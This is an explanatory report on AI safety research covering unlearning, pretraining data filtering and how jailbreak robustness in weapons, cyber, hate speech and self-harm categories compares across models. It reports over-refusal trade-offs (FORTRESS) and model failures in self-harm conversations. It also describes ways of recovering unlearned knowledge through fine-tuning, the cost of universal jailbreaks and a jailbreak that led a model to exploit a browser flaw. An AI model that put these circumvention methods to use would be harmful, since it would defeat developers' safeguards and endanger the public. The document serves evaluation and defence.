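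Suppose each activation has only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). If the activation on a sentence about a virus is (2, 5), the first term is (2 − 6)² + (5 − 8)² = 25. Training moves the activation towards (6, 8), which has nothing to do with viruses because the direction was random. If the activation on a harmless sentence has meanwhile drifted from (1, 2) to (1, 3), then |b − b′|² is 1. With α at 100, this drift adds 100 to the total, so training strongly pushes the activation back towards (1, 2).

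The target is also much further from zero than the original activation. Li, Pan and colleagues think such large values in the early layers are hard for later layers to process. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, by Dang, Pham and colleagues, gives a theoretical account in which the change makes the model less confident about each next token.

RMU lowered three open models' scores on dangerous topics to near the level of random guessing, with little change in their general knowledge. The last column shows results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

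| Model | Biology (WMDP), % | Cybersecurity (WMDP), % | General knowledge (MMLU), % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

RMU's main drawback, which the average over 57 subjects obscures, is that it also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. This knowledge is harmless, and many students need it. The Wikipedia text used as the retain set did not train the model to keep it. The team had collected harmless biology and computing texts that might have helped, but found that RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, since similar text can teach the model the forgotten material again. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage.

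Newer methods have reduced this loss of harmless knowledge but not eliminated it. *RA²* (2026) compares several methods on Zephyr-7B and includes a measure of harmless knowledge close to the forgotten material. RMU scored 29.4% on this measure and the new method scored 41.8%, while their scores on the dangerous questions were similar. Two methods that left most of the dangerous knowledge in place scored about 56%, which gives some idea of how much harmless knowledge a model still loses.

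### Early unlearning of harmful responses

Researchers had already tried unlearning on harmful behaviour. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) used gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards on harmful answers:

new w = w + λ × (∂L/∂w)

Here w is a weight, L is larger when the model is less likely to produce the harmful answer, and λ is the size of the step. Ordinary training subtracts the slope of L to make a text more likely, while gradient ascent adds it to make the text less likely. Gradient ascent was attractive because developers needed only examples of bad answers, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback also needs good ones.

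The formula doesn't specify what the model should do instead. The survey *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that gradient ascent alone did not remove harmful responses well enough, and that keeping normal performance was harder than unlearning. Gradient ascent also doesn't truly reverse training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that the result of training depends on the whole path the weights took, and that each piece of knowledge is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes.

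*Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) includes another early approach among its comparison methods. Developers train a copy of the model on harmful answers, record how its weights change, and subtract that change from the original model's weights.

These methods worked badly on dangerous knowledge. In *RA²*'s comparison, subtracting the change lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP score to 24.5%, but its general knowledge score also fell to 24.7%, both about what random guessing would score. Gradient ascent left the model with 29.9% on WMDP and 34.2% on general knowledge, while RMU left it with 27.0% and 56.4%. When Li, Pan and colleagues tried the 2023 method for harmful responses, the biology score fell only from 63.7% to 59.5%, while a score for ordinary conversation fell from 7.33 to 1.00.

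The two problems also differ in what counts as success. If a model that used to write a racist tirade now produces gibberish, the unlearning has worked, but that would not be enough for weapons knowledge. The WMDP benchmark compares the probabilities a model assigns to four possible answers, so a model that has only learned to refuse can still assign the highest probability to the correct one.

### Removed or hidden?

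Łucki and colleagues tested whether unlearning removes dangerous knowledge or only makes it harder to reach. They compared RMU with ordinary refusal training on the same topics by trying to recover the knowledge with several methods that assume full access to the model's weights.

Zephyr-7B originally scored 64.4% on the biology questions. RMU lowered this to 29.9% and refusal training to 27.9%, so the two looked equally effective judging by the models' answers. Recovery methods then raised the score to 64.7% for the RMU model and 57.3% for the refusal-trained model. Most of these methods did not change the weights, so the knowledge must still have been in them. A little further training on unrelated material also restored most of it.

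The researchers conclude that unlearning largely obscures knowledge instead of erasing it. RMU did better in one respect, making correct answers much harder to read from the activations in the model's middle layers. But like refusal, it depended heavily on particular directions in the activations. On this evidence, RMU is more like refusal training than its name suggests, and shares some of its weaknesses.

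Li, Pan and colleagues found the unlearning method RMU robust to an automated jailbreak search, which defeated an ordinary model in under 50 steps but still failed after more than seven hours against an unlearned one. Łucki and colleagues adapted the same kind of search to RMU and recovered much of the score the model had lost through unlearning. The earlier result therefore mostly showed that an attack designed to overcome refusals works poorly against RMU.

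*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) has since found that unlearning lasts longer if developers train a fresh model to imitate the one that unlearned the material. The fresh model copies the old one's behaviour but has much less opportunity to pick up the knowledge still hidden in it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) summarises this work as showing that the resulting model can match one trained only on harmless data. But the method requires developers to train a model from scratch, and the experiments on it used models of at most 500 million parameters.

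### Filtering biology out of the training data

Developers who already plan to train a model from scratch could leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, one with unfiltered data and the others with filtered versions.

The filter used a list of key terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific papers related to the WMDP questions. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, were kept. The strictest version removed the rest. In the last phase of training, a milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the strictest version would have removed, which cut the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. The filtering took less than 1% of the training computation.

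O'Brien and colleagues also had to correct a flaw in the test. Someone who knows no biology can score 46% on the WMDP biology questions by always picking the longest answer, so older scores probably overstate models' knowledge. When the researchers hid the options and checked which answer a model rated most probable, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no visible loss in general abilities.

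The filtered models also resisted attacks of up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over ten times as much as models protected after training could resist. Further training on harmless text did not restore the filtered-out knowledge either, whereas it quickly undid circuit breakers.

The researchers admit that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps of training can probably run several thousand. They think an attacker's main difficulty may be finding good material, and point out that WMDP's questions and texts cost over $200,000 to produce. That expense would deter an amateur more than a government.

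O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, but this gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it familiarised them with the style of the subject. Their other results are also limited, because the models were small and had not been trained as chatbots, and a multiple-choice test about related facts is weak evidence of whether someone could make a weapon.

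Later experiments suggest the same, though they used medical knowledge as a proxy for weapons knowledge. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a news story about indoor farming could stay in the data without its line about salmonella. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest token-filtered model was so poor at medical text that training on unfiltered data would reach the same level with about 1/7,000 of the computation. The figure for document filtering was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. Token filtering slightly weakened performance in biology, the nearest harmless subject.

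They also measured how much further training each of their largest models needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. A model trained on data with individual tokens removed needed 13 times as many training tokens as one that had unlearned medicine with RMU, but a model trained on data with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many. Filtering's advantage over unlearning therefore depends a lot on how developers filter, and can be much smaller than the tenfold gap in *Deep Ignorance*, which compared filtering with circuit breakers.

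In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) applied gradient ascent on medical text while pretraining on filtered data. With a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens to restore the medical knowledge as after filtering alone. Gradient ascent seems much more useful before the knowledge has formed than afterwards.

### Training on toxic text

Toxicity filters have a longer history, and their results are less encouraging. In Longpre and colleagues' *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), removing roughly the most toxic 9% of the Pile, a large public text collection, reduced a model's toxic output by about 18% on a combined score. It also made the model about 1% worse at recognising toxicity. The loss is small, but a model needs to recognise toxicity in order to refuse or moderate it.

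In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a developer might do better by adding toxic text to the training data. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The share of 4chan posts ranged from 0% to 25%, and they trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

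They then tried to make the models less toxic. Their techniques included preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and steering, which pushes the activations away from a toxicity direction as the model generates text. The table gives an automated tool's toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for one of their two sets of prompts.

| Training data | No treatment | Preference training | Weak steering | Strong steering |
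|---|---|---|---|---|
| No 4chan posts | 41.4 | 38.9 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% 4chan posts | 49.5 | 27.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan was initially more toxic than the clean model, but much less toxic after treatment. Strong steering somewhat exaggerates this advantage because it damaged ordinary text prediction more in the 4chan model. Weak steering damaged both models almost equally, and the gap was still 20 points. Fine-tuning on examples of good answers, without comparisons, left the models close together, at 39.3 for the clean model and 37.6 for the 4chan model.

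Li, Chen and colleagues explain the result through the way a model arranges its features. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. They measure the overlap for feature i as

Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

where each v is a direction of length 1. If the toxicity direction is (1, 0) and the direction for some harmless feature, such as strong disagreement, is (0.8, 0.6), the overlap is 0.8. Pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity then also moves them 8 units away from disagreement. In a tiny artificial network, the team found that features which were rare in the training data overlapped more with others, and that adding examples separated them. In Olmo, simple classifiers could read toxicity from the activations slightly more accurately after training on 4chan posts.

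Preference-trained models were more toxic with 20% 4chan posts than with 10%, and the team does not recommend a particular share for other models. When the team attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, strong steering cut the success rate from 80% to 46% for the clean model and from 82% to 38.5% for the one with 10% 4chan posts. The two steered models differed by 15 successful attacks, which could be chance.

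Rewriting toxic text may be a middle way between deleting it and keeping it. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that doing this before training substantially reduced a model's toxicity, with a negligible effect on its performance in other tasks. However, strong rewriting made the text blander and sometimes removed its sarcasm or emotional force.

### Why the two results differ

*Deep Ignorance* and the 4chan experiment measured different things, though they seem to support opposite advice. O'Brien and colleagues tested what a model could still do after its training data was filtered, and how much further training it took to restore the missing capabilities. Li, Chen and colleagues tested how well a developer could suppress toxicity after training. In their models without that suppression, less toxic training data led to less toxic output, as a supporter of filtering would expect.

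O'Brien and colleagues tested one link between the two areas by using further training to attack models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered models were not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model sometimes has to understand a bad tendency to resist it, but that this does not apply to precise knowledge.

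Rathi and Radford offer a more specific explanation. They trained models with little medical knowledge to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model whose training data had medical tokens removed refused about twice as many medical questions as an unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. To refuse correctly, it only had to detect unfamiliar words. A model that has never seen toxic text can't refuse this way, because nearly all the words in toxic text also appear in the harmless text it was trained on.

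This seems right to me for ordinary insults, though it would imply an exception for coded slurs, which no harmless text contains. Filtering out weapons knowledge also has a drawback. The filtered models had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer who filters out virology may find it hard to teach the model to answer some virology questions and refuse others. The refusal result also did not hold for document filtering, after which the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

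### Models that anyone can download

Removing knowledge matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A user can run such a model without its classifiers, train it further, and keep it after the developer has discovered a problem. Refusal training is built into the weights, but users can undo it with little effort. Missing knowledge is the one protection they can't simply switch off, although they can put the work into teaching it to the model.

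In the 4chan experiment, the developer applies steering while the model runs, so a user with the weights can leave it out and have a model with a toxicity score of 49.5 instead of 41.4. The effects of preference training are in the weights, but so is what the model learned from toxic text. Li, Chen and colleagues' advice therefore suits a company that keeps control of its model better than one that releases the weights.

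Some developers of open biological models already rely on data filtering. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2, a DNA model, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the makers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. These models don't hold conversations, so offensive speech hardly arises and their developers can focus on dangerous knowledge.

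It is harder to judge what chatbot developers do in practice. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Reflection is a little more specific about Beam. It filtered out personal data and sexual and other "not safe for work" material, and says it will add filters for individual harms later. At least in this case, the filter for offensive content came before any filter for weapons knowledge, even though the research suggests that filtering weapons knowledge has a more lasting effect. Cost may be part of the reason, along with the errors and loss of data quality that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as obstacles to filtering very large datasets.

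Companies that keep their weights private can also use removal. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. A developer could make the complete version by adding the missing material near the end of training, which would cost far less than training twice. Unlike a single model with separate classifiers, the public model would still be protected if somebody turned the classifiers off by mistake.

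### Could a capable model fill the gap?

One objection to removing knowledge from a model is that a clever model can look up or work out what it doesn't remember. The objection is largely correct about looking things up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave their models a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breakers stopped the models from using the passage, but no combination of defences worked when attackers both trained the model further and supplied the text.

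O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a model can find a document by searching, a person could find it too, so the model may add little uplift. I think this underestimates what a model does with a document. In the digital biology trial, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. That result isn't conclusive, because biology had not been filtered out of the models in the trial, but it does show that access to documents is not the same as being able to use them. The reply is strongest for information that is hard to find or that nobody has published.

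The same weakness could be useful to a company that controls its model. The company could let only vetted scientists use the filtered model with a database of dual-use research, without having to maintain two sets of weights.

It is harder to assess whether a model could work out the missing knowledge by reasoning. A model that knows general chemistry might derive some missing steps, but scientists learned how a particular virus behaves in a particular animal by experiment, and reasoning alone can't reliably recover that. The experiments also involved models of at most 6.9 billion parameters, far less capable than today's leading models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from a handful supplied in the conversation.

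They add that a model that has to work out missing knowledge for itself will probably write a lot of reasoning, giving classifiers more chances to detect misuse. That would help a company running its own model, provided the model writes its reasoning down. It wouldn't help with a model that someone has downloaded and runs without classifiers.

For offensive speech, the objection applies even to small models. A user can define a slur in one sentence and ask for more like it, and the model already has all the other words it needs.

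## Whether robustness in one area predicts robustness in another

Thorough tests of safeguards are slow and expensive, so developers and government testers concentrate on a few dangerous subjects, especially biology and cyberattacks. If robustness there predicted robustness elsewhere, the same tests would also help people judge a model's defences against hate speech, harassment and encouragement of self-harm. The evidence suggests they predict those defences poorly, although few tests cover both areas in the same models.

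### Models, categories and versions

Robustness in one area could predict robustness in another across different models, across categories of harm within one model, or across successive versions of a model. In an invented example, model A resists 95% of attempts to get help with weapons and 60% of attempts to get hate speech, model B resists 85% and 50%, and model C resists 75% and 40%. The models' ranking on weapons perfectly predicts their ranking on hate speech. But anyone who expected a model to resist the same share of attempts in both areas would overestimate its resistance on hate speech by 35 percentage points.

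If the next version of model A resisted 99% of weapons attacks but still only 60% of hate speech attacks, its improvement on weapons would not have predicted an improvement on hate speech, even though the order of the three models would be unchanged.

### Compliance and harm

Most tests of robustness measure how often a model does what an attacker asks. Early jailbreak studies often counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues showed that this exaggerated the danger. Many jailbreaks that stopped a model from refusing also produced vague or useless answers, and some made the model less capable in general. Their benchmark gives a refusal a score of zero and scores other answers by how specific and convincing they are.

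*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 500 adversarial requests about weapons, terrorism and crime, written with experienced testers. For each request, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about the model's answer, such as whether it gives specific quantities. A panel of AI judges votes on each question, and the votes determine a risk score from 0 to 100.

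Even a high risk score doesn't establish uplift, since a detailed answer may still be wrong. The UK AI Security Institute partly addresses this by checking accuracy. The forbidden information its universal jailbreaks extract is almost as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would supply.

For hate speech, the success rate is close to a measure of harm, so a 10% rate there measures something different from a 10% rate for weapons help.

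### One failure or twenty answers

Persistence also pays off differently in the two areas. If a safeguard fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

P(at least one failure in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a safeguard fails 0.1% of the time, a person who tries 1,000 times to get a single racist tirade has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once.

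When an attacker needs many correct answers, the chances of getting each one multiply, as in Sharma and colleagues' model of an attacker who needs ten. If the attacker needs 20 answers and has a 50% chance of getting each, the chance of getting them all is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. The second safeguard fails 500 times as often per request as the first, yet it almost always leaves the attacker with an incomplete set. An incomplete set could still help an expert who can fill the gaps, but it is much less useful to a novice.

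Both calculations assume that one failure makes no other failure more likely. A universal jailbreak breaks this assumption. Suppose half of all attackers have one that works on every question, and the other half get no answers. The average success rate per question is still 50%, but the chance that a randomly chosen attacker gets all 20 answers is also 50%, about 500,000 times higher than if the failures were independent. Testers look for universal jailbreaks separately because the average rate is the same in both cases.

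Retries also help the attacker. Someone who can ask each of the 20 questions ten times, with an independent 50% chance of success each time, will get all the answers about 98% of the time. But they would have to recognise a good answer, and they might have to send up to 200 suspicious requests without losing their account.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains the model's own biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that their mistakes are less correlated. A model and a classifier that each miss 10% of attacks would together let through only 1% if their misses were independent, but 10% if they missed the same attacks.

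### Five hours for biology, ten minutes for the rest

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies reported that a team took about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but the same team took about ten minutes on other harmful categories.

That is a factor of about 30. The institute also tested two leading models, released six months apart, on biological misuse. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards on one and over 7 hours on the other, a factor of about 40. So the gap between categories within one model was nearly as large as the gap between two generations of safeguards. The model's five hours of resistance on biology gave the testers almost no basis for predicting how long it would last in other categories.

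Davies applies the finding to offensive output. A new model can look very robust in its developer's documents, and soon afterwards people post examples of its toxic output online. The documents and the examples can both be accurate, because the developer focused on a small set of misuse requests and the people posting tried other requests.

Davies admits that expert time is a rough measure. It depends partly on what attackers already know. The 10-minute attack reused a public jailbreak, while the attack that took over 7 hours needed a new one. Robustness can also vary within a category. The institute found that models sometimes answered malicious requests without any jailbreak, even though they refused similar ones.

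The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but a linear fit on capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). Capability might raise robustness in all areas together by helping a model recognise bad intentions of every kind. It can also make a model harder to protect, because the model may understand messages that a weaker monitoring model can't.

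Robustness is only weakly linked to capability, which fits the institute's view that it depends mostly on effort. A company that spends heavily on safety may beat its rivals in every category, but if most of the money goes on biology, its model may still be much less robust in other categories than in biology.

Models with little protection seem weak in many areas at once. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro using requests about CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. One public jailbreak developed for the model's predecessor worked without modification.

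FAR.AI, the nonprofit where Struppek and colleagues work, has also compared deployed models by how much it costs to jailbreak them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports results for four models on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. The team ran several hundred thousand prompts and counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. Using the team's tools, an attacker could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that worked in every area for $58, or one for cyberattacks alone for $24. Finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost under $300. The team found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

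These prices are a minimum standard. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the team left out attacks that adapt to each refusal, which skilled people would certainly use. The leaderboard also can't show whether models rank the same way on weapons and on hate speech, because it has no category for offensive output and its two strongest models are tied.

A model's failure on weapons may nevertheless be better evidence about its other defences than success would be. Developers usually guard against biological misuse more heavily than anything else, so a model that fails there probably has little protection anywhere. A model that succeeds there could still fail in ten minutes on another subject. This reading of the results is plausible, but the tests of DeepSeek, Grok and Gemini covered only high-risk subjects, so they don't confirm it for hate speech or self-harm.

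### Cyberattacks and self-harm in Fable 5

Anthropic published results for both areas when it launched Fable 5, whose classifiers did not cover self-harm or child safety.

To test the cyber safeguards, Anthropic used an automated attacker and a set of short offensive tasks that its earlier models could usually do. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of them, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7, two earlier models with their own default safeguards. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak and only two jailbreaks that worked on single tasks. None of the 2,000 submissions to a private competition succeeded.

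However, the public competition tested Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, not Fable 5 itself. Competitors couldn't automate their attacks through a direct connection to the model, or rewind a conversation after the system blocked them. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent five days adapting an earlier jailbreak and then got Opus 4.8, behind similar safeguards, to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser.

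The UK AI Security Institute attacked the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, it had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about cyberattacks. About two days later, it could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of a longer malicious task, but not reliably a whole one. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model, and it warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models.

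The results on self-harm were much weaker. Anthropic had a simulated user talk to the model over many turns, and counted the conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 did so in 58% of conversations. Mythos 5, the same model without the extra safeguards, did so in 54%, and the older Mythos Preview in 70%.

The margins of error are 13 or 14 points either way, so the ranges overlap and chance could explain the decline. But Anthropic's reviewers also read the conversations and judged the new model slightly weaker overall. It more often suggested substitute behaviours for self-harm, which are clinically contested, and more often gave users a diagnosis they hadn't mentioned.

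In child safety tests, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to every harmful message sent on its own. In longer conversations, they behaved appropriately 88% and 89% of the time, compared with 85% for Mythos Preview, a difference again within the margin of error. Reviewers found that when a user asked about the warning signs of grooming, Mythos 5 recognised that the answer could be misused, but it only added caveats and gave more specific detail than Mythos Preview had. In a few cases, the visible summary of the model's reasoning included sensitive material that its final answer withheld.

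Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 roughly tests whether the weapons classifiers help with anything else. Fable 5 did 4 points better on self-harm and 1 point worse on child safety, both well within the margins of error. Even excellent cyber safeguards could make no measurable difference to a conversation about suicide. The system prompt on Anthropic's website made a much larger difference, raising Fable 5 to 96% in both areas.

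"Robustness" is also a slightly awkward word for the self-harm results. A person in distress usually isn't trying to get past safeguards, as someone asking for malware is, and the model can fail just by agreeing too readily or giving poor advice. Training a model to detect tricks would probably do little to correct these failures.

Anthropic's simpler tests would not have shown the problem. On single messages that suggested a risk of self-harm, five Claude models all scored between 99.2% and 99.7% without a system prompt. Scores this close to the maximum can't show which model is better or whether scores in one area correlate with scores in another.

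### Biology, violence and cyberattacks in GPT-6 Astra

Fable 5's cyber results depended heavily on safeguards outside the model. With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI worked more on the model itself and published jailbreak results measured without the outside classifiers. Other AI models wrote the jailbreaks, and half of them came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each model refused. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models that OpenAI released later that month.

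| Category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cyberattacks | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

Robustness rose sharply in every category from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Protection carrying over from one area to another could explain this, but OpenAI had strengthened its training against jailbreaks in both biology and cybersecurity.

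Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, however, a rise in refusals in one area did not predict a rise in the other. Refusals of severe violence rose from 38.0% to 48.3%, while refusals of high-risk biology fell from 11.5% to 5.8%. In both cases the 95% confidence intervals for the two models don't overlap.

The order of the categories also changed. GPT-5.6 Sol was most robust on cyberattacks and least robust on biology. GPT-6 Astra had its lowest refusal rate on cyberattacks, although the five categories now differed by only a few points. A category's rank in one version was a poor guide to its rank in the next.

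The test's design partly explains the older models' low scores. OpenAI had instructed the attacking models to defeat earlier GPT models, so GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol faced jailbreaks aimed at them or at related models. Astra's developers, however, could train against the same kinds of attack. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary, compares this to letting Astra move last. Knight and colleagues tried to reduce the same bias in *FORTRESS* by developing their requests against models from several companies in roughly equal numbers.

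OpenAI also tested the models against attackers that adapt over several turns. When an attacker gets n attempts, a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, the same logic as in the repeated-attempts formula. Astra again did better than its predecessors, but according to the commentary its worst-case results were still far from 100%.

In OpenAI's tests, which left out the classifiers, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only about a tenth of severe biology jailbreaks, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the deployed product. The two teams used different attacks, but the rest of the system probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI had focused on the outer safeguards for GPT-5.6, including classifiers that read the model's activations, and then on the model itself for Astra. Someone comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's biology defences with its hate speech defences could reach opposite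 conclusions depending on whether the classifiers were running.

OpenAI reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on its challenging conversations about everyday harms. Astra improved in simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and in cases where a user's intentions become clear only gradually. Its score on hate fell slightly in a test with images, but the drop was not statistically significant. These results are consistent with a broad improvement across both areas. However, the main jailbreak tests covered only biology, violence and cyberattacks, so they don't show how well Astra resists determined attempts to extract hate speech.

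### Ranking the same models twice

Anthropic warns against comparing scores between categories in its long-conversation tests, because some categories have harder grading rules than others. A rank correlation avoids this problem. It puts the models in order within each category and measures how well the two orders agree:

ρ = 1 − (6 × Σd²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. OpenAI's results for severe biology and severe violence give these ranks:

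| Model | Rank on severe biology | Rank on severe violence | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9. This looks like strong evidence that robustness in one area predicts robustness in the other, because a random ranking on violence would produce a correlation of 0.9 or higher only about 4% of the time.

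But the five models are not independent cases, because the three GPT-6 models had the new robustness training, the two older models did not, and the jailbreaks were designed to defeat older models. All three new models therefore rank above both old ones in each category, which guarantees a rank correlation of at least 0.5 whatever the order within each generation. If that order were random, the correlation would be 0.9 or higher a third of the time. The calculation mostly shows that OpenAI improved both areas between generations.

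Neither of these categories is offensive output. Anthropic published results without the new classifiers that allow a comparison with self-harm and child safety. The coding test used requests for malware, software for spying on people, and similar things. The other columns come from the long simulated conversations, without a system prompt.

| Model | Malicious coding requests refused, % | Self-harm conversations handled appropriately, % | Child safety conversations handled appropriately, % |
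|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 90.25 | 54 ± 14 | 89 ± 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 95.24 | 61 ± 10 | 89 ± 3 |
| Mythos Preview | 95.41 | 70 ± 13 | 85 ± 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 76.60 | 74 ± 9 | 92 ± 3 |

On malicious coding, the order from best to worst is Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 4.6. On self-harm, Sonnet 4.6 moves from last to first, and each of the others moves down one place. The squared rank differences sum to 1 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 12, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − (6 × 12) / (4 × 15) = −0.2. On child safety, Sonnet 4.6 again comes first and Mythos Preview comes last, nearly the reverse of the coding order.

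Four models are too few to establish a negative relationship. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview differ by less than a fifth of a point on coding, and swapping their order would change the correlation with self-harm from −0.2 to −0.4. The coding requests also didn't include jailbreaks, and most malware is far less dangerous than a major cyberattack. Still, the results don't support the idea that a model that refuses harmful cyber requests more often will also handle self-harm better.

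Without classifiers, Mythos 5 refused a smaller share of malicious coding requests than Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8. Fable 5 has the same weights, so its strength against cyberattacks must depend heavily on its classifiers. Mythos 5 also completed 99.64% of the legitimate security tasks, against 91.12% for Mythos Preview, so it had become more willing to help with cybersecurity in general rather than simply careless. In Fable 5, the classifiers then blocked much of the harmful help.

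### Reluctant models and changing tests

*FORTRESS* measures over-refusal by pairing each adversarial request with a harmless one on a similar subject. Among four models that Knight and colleagues single out, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, at 14.09, and the highest over-refusal score, at 21.8. The corresponding scores were 21.69 and 5.2 for o1, 66.29 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 78.05 and 0.06 for DeepSeek-R1. The four models' ranking on over-refusal is the reverse of their ranking on risk, a rank correlation of −1.

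The study covered 26 models, and these four may show the trade-off unusually clearly. But a general reluctance to answer could easily create a correlation between areas even if the two defences had nothing else in common. A fair comparison would use models that refuse harmless requests at similar rates. *FORTRESS* leaves out individual well-being and offensive cyber operations, so it can't be used to test for such a correlation with self-harm.

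A broad tendency to refuse explains some of OpenAI's results better than others. GPT-6 Luna refused more cyber jailbreaks than GPT-6 Sol, and OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect this tendency. For Astra, refusals of severe biology jailbreaks rose from 10.3% to 98.2%, while refusals of harmless biology requests rose only from 1.1% to 2.2%, far too little to account for the first increase.

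The choice of test can affect a safety score as much as the choice of subject. OpenAI found that Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe biology requests without its outside safeguards. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested Astra with safeguards on and found that it refused only 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse. SecureBio used different requests, and had noted in an earlier assessment that the answers models give when they don't refuse can vary a lot in risk. The two scores differed by about 17 points, even though the lower one came from the better-protected version, so a gap of that size between biology and hate speech scores could come from the tests alone.

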